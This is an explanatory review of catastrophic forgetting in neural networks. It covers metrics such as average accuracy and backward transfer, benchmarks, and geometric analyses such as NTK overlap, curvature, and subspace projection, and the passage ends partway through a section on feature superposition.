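# Catastrophic forgetting in continual learning and geometric methods for reducing it: what the evidence shows

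## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's large loss of performance on earlier tasks when it trains on later ones. It is the main obstacle to continual learning, which means training one model on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to data from earlier tasks.

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) demonstrates forgetting with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The researchers split the ten digits into five pairs and trained a small network on each pair in turn, without returning to earlier pairs. After the fifth pair, the network's accuracy over all ten digits was 19.89%, and this varied little across twenty runs with different random seeds. A network that recognised the last two digits perfectly and none of the other eight would score about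 20%. When the same network was trained on all ten digits mixed together, for the same total number of steps, it reached 98.17%. The network was therefore able to learn all ten digits, and the low score was due to the order of training.

### Early history

According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that forgetting would be mild. They expected the many small weight changes for a new task to mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks.

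McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network can abruptly lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They first trained a network on 17 addition facts involving the number one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got all of them right, then trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the share of correct answers on the original facts fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials, to 1% five trials later, and to zero by fifteen trials. People forget more gradually, as in a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood in which volunteers slowly lost one list of word pairs as they learned a second. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar problem and again saw an abrupt collapse, which is why they chose the word "catastrophic".

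Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks meant to model human recognition memory. He also found that as learning went on, the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones either fell or went up and down, a problem that gets less attention now.

The first remedies already used geometric ideas. French attributed forgetting to overlap between the activity patterns that old and new items produce inside the network, and nearly all the early techniques tried to reduce that overlap. Some recoded the inputs to be orthogonal (at right angles to each other), and others forced each item to use only a few hidden units (a sparse code). This reduced forgetting, but the sparse codes generalised less well to new examples.

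Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) wrote in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* that the subject had received little attention since the deep learning revival of 2006. They tested many networks on three pairs of tasks with different degrees of similarity and found that catastrophic forgetting also occurred in the newer architectures.

### Stability, plasticity and a different problem with a similar name

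Stability is the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity is the ability to learn new ones. The two conflict. When a network is free to change every weight, it learns the new task and overwrites the old one. Freezing the weights prevents this, but the network then learns nothing new. Most remedies for forgetting restrict how the weights may change, so they tend to reduce the network's ability to learn later tasks.

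Loss of plasticity is a different problem from forgetting. After long training, a network becomes worse at learning anything new, even when nothing restricts its weights. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built thousands of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart. They tested it only on the task it had just learned, so forgetting could not affect the score. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, or worse.

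In another experiment, they added new classes five at a time and kept training on all the old ones. Even with access to old data, the most reliable protection against forgetting, the final network was 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch on the same data. Continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values helped. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) adds theory and experiments indicating that deep networks without nonlinear units do not lose plasticity, though such networks can learn only linear representations.

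### Three test settings

How bad forgetting looks depends heavily on what the model has to do at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) separated three settings that earlier papers had often mixed up. The five-pair digit test, called Split MNIST, can be used in all three. Suppose the pairs are 0/1, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7 and 8/9, and the test image shows a 2.

| Setting | What the model must answer | Mapping to learn | Fine-tuning | Joint training |
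|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | "This is from the 2/3 task. Is it a 2 or a 3?" | image and task → label within the task | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| Domain-incremental | "Is it the first or second digit of its pair?" (here, even or odd) | image → label within the task | 60.13% | 98.59% |
| Class-incremental | "Which of the ten digits is it?" | image → task and label | 19.89% | 98.17% |

The accuracies come from the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues. Fine-tuning here means plain training on each task in turn, and joint training means training on all tasks' data at once. Guessing would score 50% in the first two rows and 10% in the last. Class-incremental learning is hard because the model must both retain earlier tasks and distinguish digits it never saw in the same task, such as 1 and 2.

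The settings usually use different classifier heads. A head is the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. In task-incremental tests each task normally has its own head, and the tester switches on the right one. In the other two settings all tasks share a single head, with two output units for the even-or-odd question and ten for the full set of digits. Papers often call tests "multi-headed" or "single-headed", but van de Ven and Tolias point out that these labels don't fully identify the setting. A network can also use the task's identity in its hidden layers, and a shared head leaves open whether the model has to work out which task it faces. The setting matters because a method can come close to joint training in the task-incremental setting and do no better than fine-tuning in the class-incremental one.

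### Average accuracy and backward transfer

The two standard measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After the model finishes each task, they test it on every task and write the results in a table. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the last row:

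$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

Backward transfer (BWT) is the mean change in accuracy on each earlier task between the moment the model learned it and the end:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

A negative BWT means forgetting. A positive one means that later tasks improved the earlier skills, which is rare.

In an invented example, two networks learn three binary classification tasks in sequence, and guessing gives 50% accuracy on each. One network trains freely, while the other is nearly frozen after its first task.

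| Just trained on | Free: task 1 | Free: task 2 | Free: task 3 | Frozen: task 1 | Frozen: task 2 | Frozen: task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | – | – | 95 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 70 | 95 | – | 95 | 60 | – |
| Task 3 | 55 | 60 | 95 | 95 | 60 | 55 |

For the free network, ACC is (55 + 60 + 95) / 3 = 70%, and BWT is ((55 − 95) + (60 − 95)) / 2 = −37.5 points. For the nearly frozen network, ACC is also (95 + 60 + 55) / 3 = 70%, but BWT is zero because the network learned almost nothing after the first task and so had little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest preferring the model with the higher BWT when two models have similar ACC, which here means the nearly frozen network. Someone who needs the network to perform tasks 2 and 3 might prefer the free one.

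The problem shows up in the diagonal of the table, which gives the accuracy on each task just after training on it. The mean of the diagonal, often called learning accuracy, is 95% for the free network and 70% for the frozen one. ACC equals learning accuracy plus $(T-1)/T$ times BWT, so when a paper reports ACC and BWT, it is worth calculating learning accuracy from them to see how much the model learned in the first place.

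This happens in practice. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a separate small network for each of twenty tasks made by rotating the MNIST digits. Separate networks cannot interfere with each other, so BWT was zero. But each had only a twentieth of the hidden units of a full-sized network, and ACC was 0.56 after one pass through the data and 0.67 after five. A single full-sized network trained on shuffled data from all the tasks reached 0.83 after one pass and 0.89 after five.

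In the same experiment, plain sequential training had a BWT of −0.08 with one pass per task and −0.40 with five, so BWT scores from papers that use different amounts of training may not be comparable. Some of the difference is presumably because a network that learns a task less well has less accuracy to lose on it.

A drop in accuracy can also overstate how much a network has forgotten. French describes a "savings" measure, which Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced, based on how long the network takes to relearn the old material. Networks that appeared to have lost everything often relearned it very quickly, although later work found cases where more had been lost.

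### Reference points

Fine-tuning shows how a network performs with no protection against forgetting, and joint training shows how it could perform with all the data available. Joint training minimises the total loss over all tasks. A continual learner has the same goal but cannot compute that loss because the old data are gone. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify this as the root of forgetting. Joint training is better treated as a reference than as an upper bound, as papers often call it, because a method that benefits from the order of the tasks could in principle outperform it.

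A useful third reference for task-incremental tests is a set of separate small networks, one per task, with the same total number of parameters. In the 2022 comparison, on ten tasks of ten image classes each, fine-tuning ended at 61.43%, separate networks at 76.83% and joint training at 78.78%. A method that beats fine-tuning by fifteen points on this test therefore only about matches separate networks, which share nothing between tasks.

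### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on geometric methods comes from four image benchmarks. The versions below are from *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021). The paper's joint-training scores roughly indicate how hard each one is.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Heads | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 tasks of 10 digits, with a different pixel shuffle for each task | Shared | 96.70% |
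| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 tasks of 10 classes | Separate | 79.58% |
| Split miniImageNet | 20 tasks of 5 classes | Separate | 69.46% |
| 5-Datasets | 5 tasks of 10 classes, each from a different dataset | Separate | 91.54% |

Permuted MNIST comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. For each new task, the experimenter rearranges the pixels of every image in the same random way, so the digits stay the same but the inputs look unrelated to those of other tasks. It is a fairly gentle test. In van de Ven and Tolias's version, also with ten tasks, plain fine-tuning with a shared ten-way head still finished at 78.51%. The test is also unlike anything a deployed model would encounter, and Farquhar and Gal (2018) used it as one of their main examples when they criticised the field's testing practices in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*.

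CIFAR-100 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 500 training images per class. MiniImageNet also has 100 classes, and its twenty-task sequence is harder for methods that use up part of the network with each task. In both benchmarks, every task comes from the same dataset and the classes are similar in style. Li and colleagues argue that this gives models an artificial shortcut. They found that many methods did markedly worse under more realistic conditions, including tasks that mix classes from different domains.

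The 5-Datasets sequence, from *Adversarial Continual Learning* (Ebrahimi, Meier and colleagues, 2020), is more varied. It combines CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). A network can still forget earlier datasets in such a sequence when each has a separate head. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (2020) reports results for a network with separate heads that trained on the same five datasets in another order, without any method for reducing forgetting. At the end, the network scored 64.62% on CIFAR-10, its last task, and 17.39% on MNIST, its first task and one of the easiest image datasets.

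The usual benchmark for language models is TRACE, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assembled from eight datasets. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) lists them: C-STANCE (judging the stance of Chinese texts), FOMC (classifying statements about US monetary policy), MeetingBank (summarising meetings), Py150 (completing Python code), ScienceQA (answering science questions), two sets of NumGLUE arithmetic problems, and 20Minuten (simplifying German news).

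The TRACE average combines scores from different metrics. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), four of the tasks are scored by exact match, ScienceQA by the first letter of the answer, and Py150 by how similar the generated code is to the reference. That paper uses 500 test examples per task, while the 2025 paper uses 16,000 in total, or 2,000 per task, so scores from different papers may not come from the same test set. Wang and colleagues also found that training on TRACE significantly reduced the models' general ability and their ability to follow instructions. BWT over the eight tasks would not measure that loss, because those skills were not among the tasks.

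### The linear algebra

Geometric methods treat weights, gradients and activations as vectors and identify which directions old tasks use. A subspace is the set of all directions you can get by combining a few chosen ones. For example, two arrows that don't lie along the same line define a plane. A subspace is convenient to store as a matrix $M$ whose columns span it, are perpendicular to each other and have length one.

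Orthogonal projection, in the sense used from here on, removes from a vector $v$ the part that lies inside the subspace:

$$v' = v - MM^{\top}v$$

If a protected subspace has the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the part of $v = (2, 1)$ along that direction is $(1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting this part from $v$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the protected direction.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions worth protecting. It writes a matrix $A$ as

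$$A = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest and rank the directions $u_i$ by how much of the matrix they account for. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, their squares are 100, 9 and 1, so the leading direction accounts for 91% of the total and the leading two for 99%. A method that wants to cover 95% keeps two.

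Let the columns of $A$ be the inputs that a layer receives on an old task. The inputs have no component along directions with a singular value of zero, which together form the null space. Weight changes confined to the null space do not change the layer's output on those inputs.

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. If the columns of $M_1$ and $M_2$ are orthonormal bases for the subspaces, the singular values of $M_1^{\top}M_2$ are the cosines of the angles. Two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share at least a line, so their smallest principal angle is zero, and the other is the angle between the planes. If every principal angle is 90 degrees, the subspaces are orthogonal.

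### Families of remedy

The 2024 overview by van de Ven and colleagues sorts methods for reducing forgetting into six families. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into the training on a new one. Parameter regularisers, the best known of which is elastic weight consolidation, penalise changes to weights that are important for old tasks. Functional regularisers instead penalise changes in the network's outputs on chosen inputs. Optimisation-based methods change how each update is made, for instance by projecting it away from directions that are important for old tasks. Context-dependent methods give each task its own units, weights or added modules. Template-based classifiers keep a typical example or a small model of each class and choose the class that best fits the input. Li and colleagues add a family developed around large pretrained models, whose methods adapt the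 model's existing features instead of learning new ones from scratch.

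## How an update for a new task changes the answers on an old one

Training on a new task updates a network's weights without reference to the old task. Both tasks use the same weights, so the answers on the old task change too. For a single linear layer, simple algebra gives the exact size of this change, and much of the theory of forgetting in deep networks extends that calculation.

### One linear layer

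Take a model with one output, $f(x) = w^{\top}x$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ holds the weights. For a training example with target $y$, the error is $e = w^{\top}x - y$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w = e\,x,$$

the error times the input. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of this gradient, so the weights can only move along the line through $x$. The error determines how far they go and which way.

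Now let $a$ be an input from the old task. One step on the new example changes the model's output on $a$ by

$$-\eta\, e\,(x^{\top}a).$$

This change in the old answer, called interference, depends on how wrong the model is on the new example and how much the new input overlaps with the old one. If the inputs $x$ and $a$ are perpendicular, or if the model already gets the new example right, the old answer does not change.

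Over many steps, the weight changes add up to a combination of the new inputs, which lies in the subspace those inputs span. An old input perpendicular to that subspace therefore keeps its output however long training continues. The same holds for a layer with several outputs, where the gradient is a matrix and each row is the input multiplied by one output's error.

When a model has more weights than it needs for a task, many different weight settings fit the task perfectly. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use the fact that gradient descent on a linear model ends at the setting closest to where it started:

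$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + X^{+}(y - Xw_{\text{old}}).$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the new inputs, and the pseudoinverse $X^{+}$ maps the errors to the smallest weight change that corrects them. The rule does not favour a solution that also fits the old task, even when one exists.

### An example with two weights

Suppose the old task has a single input, $(1, 0)$, with target 1. Training the weights from zero brings them to $(1, 0)$. The new task also has a single input, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, at an angle $\theta$ to the old one, with target 0.

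The model's output on the new input is $\cos\theta$ when it should be 0. To correct this, training subtracts $\cos\theta$ times the new input:

$$w = (1, 0) - \cos\theta\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) = (\sin^2\theta,\; -\sin\theta\cos\theta).$$

The output on the old input is just the first weight, $\sin^2\theta$. Its target is 1, so the remaining error is $\cos^2\theta$.

| Angle between inputs | Weights after the new task | Output on the old input (target 1) | Error |
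|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | (0.75, −0.43) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 45° | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30° | (0.25, −0.43) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0° | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The cosine appears twice, as the model's initial error on the new input and as the overlap between the weight change and the old input.

At 60 degrees, the weights $(1, -0.58)$ fit both tasks perfectly and are 0.58 away from the starting point. Gradient descent instead ends at a solution 0.50 away, which reduces the old task's answer by a quarter. Projection can produce the slightly longer move that keeps the old answer intact. At 0 degrees, the two tasks require different answers to the same input, so no weights fit both.

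Overlap causes forgetting here because the tasks conflict. Evron and colleagues assume that one weight vector of limited length fits every task, so tasks at 0 degrees cannot conflict. Under that assumption, intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after a single pass through two tasks.

### Which weight changes cost nothing

The same idea carries over to any smooth loss. Let $w^*$ be the weights at the end of the old task and $\Delta$ the total change that the new task makes to them. A Taylor expansion of the old task's loss $L$ gives

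$$L(w^* + \Delta) - L(w^*) \approx g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta.$$

The vector $g$ is the slope of the old loss at $w^*$. The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of that loss and describes its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes in each direction. If $w^*$ is a minimum, $g$ is zero, so forgetting is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$.

The eigenvectors $v_i$ of $H$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along each one. In these terms,

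$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^{\top}\Delta)^2.$$

Moving the weights by 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss on the old task by 0.5. Moving them the same distance along a direction with curvature 0.01 raises it by 0.00005, and along a direction with zero curvature the loss does not rise.

In the two-weight example, the curvature is 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second, because the old input has a zero in the second position. At 60 degrees, $\Delta$ is $(-0.25, -0.43)$ and the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.03$, which is exactly the loss for an error of 0.25. The second weight moved further than the first, but its movement did not increase the loss on the old task.

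The short form of the expansion assumes that the old task's loss is at a minimum. Kwapong (2026) tested how much this assumption matters in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* by splitting the estimated damage into a slope part and a curvature part, 20 steps into training on a new task. The study used small networks, and each task was a pair of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. When the network had learned its tasks to an average accuracy of 97–99%, curvature accounted for 65–75% of the estimated damage in the task-incremental setting and about 90% in the domain-incremental one.

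In the task-incremental setting, slope accounted for 57% of the damage in a small convolutional network that reached only 78% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 tasks, and it predicted forgetting better than curvature did. When Kwapong trained a small network on features from a frozen pretrained model, accuracy on the same images rose to 97% and curvature dominated again. Dropping the slope term is therefore reasonable when the network has learned the task well, but it can be badly wrong when the task is only half learned. Huang (2026), in *Structural Origins of Catastrophic Forgetting in Self-Supervised Continual Learning*, keeps the term in a bound on forgetting because one can rarely verify that a deep network has reached an exact minimum.

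### Why updates hit the costly directions

In a trained deep network, the loss has high curvature along only a tiny fraction of directions in weight space. A random change to the weights would lie almost entirely outside these directions, so one might expect the same of an update for an unrelated task.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained a residual network, a small vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, and compared each new-task update with the curvature of the old task's loss. Nearly 10% of the update, by squared length, lay along the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, more than a hundred times the share expected for an update in a random direction. Updates also aligned with high-curvature directions when the old task was classifying images and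 the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Random weight changes caused negligible forgetting.

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that a layer's weight update is the product of its error and its input. In a deep network, the input comes through the layers below, and the error comes back through the layers above. Training on the old task leaves those layers with weights that tend to pass a few directions strongly and suppress the rest, so signals from the new task come out in the same few directions that the old task relies on. The effect requires at least two layers, because a single layer has no others for the signals to pass through, and it gets stronger with depth.

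Peng and colleagues prove this only for the first training step, in deep networks without nonlinear units, and for new tasks made by randomly rotating the old inputs. Their experiments also show the alignment in ordinary nonlinear networks, but why it arises there is still unknown.

The same experiments tested the second-order formula. Early in training on the new task, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$ followed the measured rise in the old loss fairly well. Later, higher-order terms also contributed. The slope term alone accounted for little of the rise and sometimes had the wrong sign.

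### Deep networks and the neural tangent kernel

To calculate interference in a deep network, one needs something to play the part of the input. The natural choice is the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights, $\nabla f(x)$, which lists how sensitive the output on $x$ is to each weight. In a linear model this list is just $x$. In a deep network, a small training step on a new example $x$ changes the output on an old input $a$ by approximately

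$$-\eta\, e\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}\nabla f(a).$$

The dot product $\nabla f(x)^{\top}\nabla f(a)$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. Two images that look very different can have a large NTK value if the network relies on the same weights to process them.

If the sensitivities stayed constant during training, the network would act as a linear model with $\nabla f(x)$ in place of $x$, and everything above about linear models would apply. In very wide networks, the sensitivities stay nearly constant with some weight scalings. Researchers call this lazy training because the internal features barely change.

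Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, worked out forgetting under this assumption. Put the sensitivities for the old task's examples in the rows of a matrix with SVD $U_A\Sigma_A V_A^{\top}$, and do the same for the new task $B$. After training on $B$, the outputs on the old examples have changed by

$$\delta = U_A\,\Sigma_A\,(V_A^{\top}V_B)\,M_B\,r_B.$$

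The rightmost factor, $r_B$, is what the model still has to learn on the new task (targets minus current outputs), and $M_B$ converts this into weight changes along the new task's directions. The NTK overlap matrix $V_A^{\top}V_B$ then gives the components of those changes along the old task's directions, and $\Sigma_A$ scales them by how strongly the old outputs respond.

The singular values of the overlap matrix are the cosines of the principal angles between the two tasks' subspaces. If every angle is 90 degrees, the old outputs don't change. A small angle causes substantial forgetting only when the old task's outputs are sensitive to changes along that direction and training on the new task still has error to correct there. The changes from several later tasks add up, and the update for one task can reverse forgetting caused by another.

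Doan and colleagues trained networks on fifteen tasks of rotated MNIST digits. Accuracy on the first task fell less when the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix between the first and fifteenth tasks was smaller. They also checked whether the NTK really stays constant. On their version of Split CIFAR it stopped changing after the first task, but on the MNIST benchmarks it kept changing steadily.

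How much a network's features change during training strongly affects how much it forgets. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 split into tasks. They varied one parameter from near 0, where training is lazy and features barely change, to 1, where the network fully learns features. When the network saw all the data together, more feature learning always reduced the error. When it learned the tasks in sequence, forgetting was low up to a value of about 0.1 and then rose sharply, and final performance was best near that point. Making a network wider reduced forgetting only when it also made training lazier.

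Forgetting is easy to calculate when the NTK is constant, but it also tends to be mild in that case. The networks that forget most are those whose features change during training, and Doan and colleagues' formula is least reliable for those networks.

### An exact result for frozen features

Many practitioners freeze a large pretrained network and train only a linear layer on top. This setup satisfies the assumption exactly because the features $\phi(x)$ that enter the linear layer never change.

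For this case, Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, proves that forgetting equals what he calls the interference energy:

$$L_A(w_B) - L_A(w_A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_A\Delta, \qquad \Sigma_A = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top}\right].$$

The average is over the old task's inputs, so $\Sigma_A$ (not the $\Sigma$ in the SVD above) shows which feature directions the old task uses and how strongly. The proof assumes squared loss, an old task that the linear layer can fit as well as any model could, and training to convergence. It is one line long because, with frozen features, the loss is exactly quadratic and $\Sigma_A$ is its Hessian. An update is harmless to the old task if and only if it lies in the null space of $\Sigma_A$.

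Störk confirmed the identity to machine precision on 160 random pairs of tasks. He then split a set of 1,797 small digit images into five two-class tasks and passed them through a fixed random layer with 300 features. Predicted and measured forgetting had a correlation of 0.999. Each task substantially used only about two of the 300 feature dimensions, which left most of them available for the other tasks.

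When two tasks need different answers along a shared direction, some loss is unavoidable, but it can be shifted from one task to the other. In one constructed case, unprotected training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Blocking the harmful part of the update kept the old task's loss at zero but left a loss of 13.94 on the new task. A compromise between the tasks can reduce the total loss. In the two-weight example at 0 degrees, a first weight of 0.5 gives each task an error of 0.5 and a total loss of 0.25, compared with 0.5 under full forgetting. Störk found the same halving in his simulations. He also built a method that decides when tasks should share a direction.

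In networks trained end to end, the features change and the prediction of forgetting becomes less accurate. The correlation between predicted and measured forgetting stayed at 0.93–0.95 for a shallow network up to moderate step sizes, but fell to 0.2–0.4 for deeper networks.

Störk restores a correlation of 1.00 at every depth he tested by replacing $\Sigma_A$ with the curvature averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. This is expected, because the averaged formula is an exact rewriting of the change in loss and must match it once the average is accurate. Calculating the average requires the old task's loss at points along that line, but training has not yet reached the new weights when the next update is chosen. The formula can therefore explain forgetting afterwards but cannot be used to choose the update, and Störk's own method relies on a running estimate.

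### Predicting which old answers will change

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, start from nearly the same equation as Doan and colleagues but ask which old outputs will move, and by how much. Their predictor is

$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,(K_{BB} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,r_B.$$

$K_{AB}$ holds the NTK values between old and new examples, and $K_{BB}$ holds those among the new examples. $r_B$ is the current output minus the target on the new task, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an optional penalty on moving away from the old weights. Applying the inverse to $r_B$ gives how much each new example must contribute to the weight change for the model to fit the new task, and multiplying by $K_{AB}$ converts those contributions into changes in the old outputs. In the two-weight example, $K_{AB}$ and $r_B$ are both $\cos\theta$ and $K_{BB}$ is 1, so with no penalty the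 predicted change is $-\cos^2\theta$, as before. All of these quantities can be computed before training on the new task begins, but the calculation needs some old inputs.

The experiments used Split MNIST with a small fully connected network, Split CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of about 200,000 weights, and Split CIFAR-100 with frozen pretrained networks. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was above 0.99 on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10. On the frozen networks, it was 0.994 for a ResNet-18 and practically 1 for two vision transformers, but these results mainly confirm the algebra because only a linear layer was trained.

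The change in the old outputs is concentrated in a few directions. Hidekel and Raviv treat all the outputs on a set of old examples as one long vector, so a direction is a pattern of change across those outputs, such as the score for "zero" falling on every image. They call the few directions in which the old outputs change most easily the vulnerable subspace. In a Split MNIST test with 500 old outputs, one direction carried 78% of the squared change and six carried 97%. When they replaced the new task's errors with random ones of the same overall size, it took 52 directions to account for half of the squared change. The concentration therefore comes from the pattern of the new task's errors as well as the shape of the kernel.

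They also tested whether the overall size of $K_{AB}$ could serve as a simpler forecast of how much the old task's outputs change. The rank correlation between the two was 0.88 on Split MNIST, over ten task pairs and three random seeds. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.36 with a p-value of 0.053, so it is uncertain whether the two are related there.

### Can a method fix its subspace once?

Many geometric methods identify the directions an old task uses when that task ends, and then protect them. This works only if those directions don't change during later training. Hidekel and Raviv attribute the weak CIFAR-10 correlation to features that change more in convolutional networks. If they are right, such methods would be less effective in those networks.

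The correlation alone is weak evidence for that. The size of $K_{AB}$ doesn't account for the errors on the new task, which the full predictor includes and which proved decisive in their own control experiment. Even when two tasks overlap heavily, training on the new one may cause little forgetting if the model already gets it mostly right.

They measured rotation more directly by recalculating the vulnerable subspace on the same first-task images after each new task and comparing it with the original. The mean principal angle levelled off at 25.9 degrees after four further tasks on Split MNIST, and was 34.0 degrees on CIFAR-10. A direction that has turned 25.9 degrees away from the original subspace still has 81% of its squared length inside it, and one that has turned 34 degrees has 69%. But a few directions turned by 80 degrees or more, which leaves them almost entirely unprotected. Because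 a single direction can account for most of the forgetting, the average is not very reassuring.

Hidekel and Raviv also tried penalizing changes in the vulnerable subspace, which they calculated once at the end of each task and then kept fixed. On class-incremental Split MNIST, the penalty cut the change in that subspace from 305.1 to 2.0 and raised final accuracy from 19.7% to 77.9%. It helped far less on CIFAR-10, where the change fell from 146.6 to 30.8 and accuracy rose from 17.5% to 32.0%. Accuracy on each CIFAR-10 task still dropped by an average of 51.6 points after the network had learned it.

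Kwapong's results are consistent with this. He ranked pairs of tasks by expected forgetting, using a measure of how the old task's curvature acts on the new task's gradient. In the domain-incremental setting on CIFAR-10 features, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.46 with actual forgetting when it used curvature stored at the end of the old task. Recalculating the curvature from old data at the current weights gave 0.81. Storing 100 curvature directions instead of 20 gave only 0.49, so the problem was the age of the information, not the amount. The pretrained network was frozen in this test, so training only the small nonlinear network on top was enough to make the stored curvature out of date.

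The elastic weight consolidation penalty, however, still had a correlation of 0.84 in the same test, although it was calculated from equally old information stored at the end of a task. Kwapong suggests that this is because the penalty mostly tracks how far the weights have moved. That makes it a decent warning of forgetting, but it gives little indication of which direction the weights could safely move in.

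A fixed subspace can also protect too much. Störk simulated a stream of tasks that each used about four directions, which rotated slightly between tasks. A method that stored each task's directions permanently added every rotated copy as new, until it had filled all 60 dimensions and could learn nothing more. A running estimate stayed at about four directions and kept 93% of the space free. The simulation made the old directions obsolete by design, but in real tasks they may still matter.

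With frozen features and a linear layer on top, a method can safely calculate the subspace once. In networks that train end to end, the evidence favours updating it, though that evidence comes from small networks and short task sequences. Doan and colleagues found a steadier NTK on Split CIFAR than on MNIST, so the use of CIFAR images does not fully explain this result. Updating the subspace properly usually requires some old data, which these methods are meant to do without. Strict protection may reduce the need for updates, because if every layer's outputs on old inputs stay the same, so do the next layer's inputs. The subspace is more likely to become outdated in methods that protect only the strongest directions, because small changes in the early layers alter the inputs to every later layer.

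## What happens to the earlier representations

A network can fail an old task because it no longer computes the features the task needs, or because it still computes them but its final layer no longer uses them correctly. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme hypothetical example of the second case. If training only shuffled the order of a network's features, the old final layer would apply its weights to the wrong ones, and accuracy would collapse even though no information was lost.

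If forgetting happens mainly because the final layer no longer maps the earlier features to the right outputs, retraining that layer on some old data can fix it. If the features themselves disappear, a method has to protect them while the network learns the new task.

### Features as directions

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe both kinds of failure geometrically. A feature, in their sense, is a pattern in the input (a curved edge, say, or the colour yellow) that a layer encodes as a direction in its activations. The layer's activation vector for an input $x$ is then a weighted sum:

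$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in the input, and the direction and length of the feature vector $\phi_i$ describe how the layer encodes it. This is a working assumption with a good deal of support, but some features seem to need more than one dimension.

A layer can encode more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The feature vectors then cannot all be perpendicular, so a later layer that reads one feature also picks up some of the others. Allocated capacity measures how exclusively a feature occupies its direction:

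$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^{\top}\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^{\top}\phi_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all the layer's features, including $i$. Capacity is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others and 0 for a feature whose vector has shrunk to zero.

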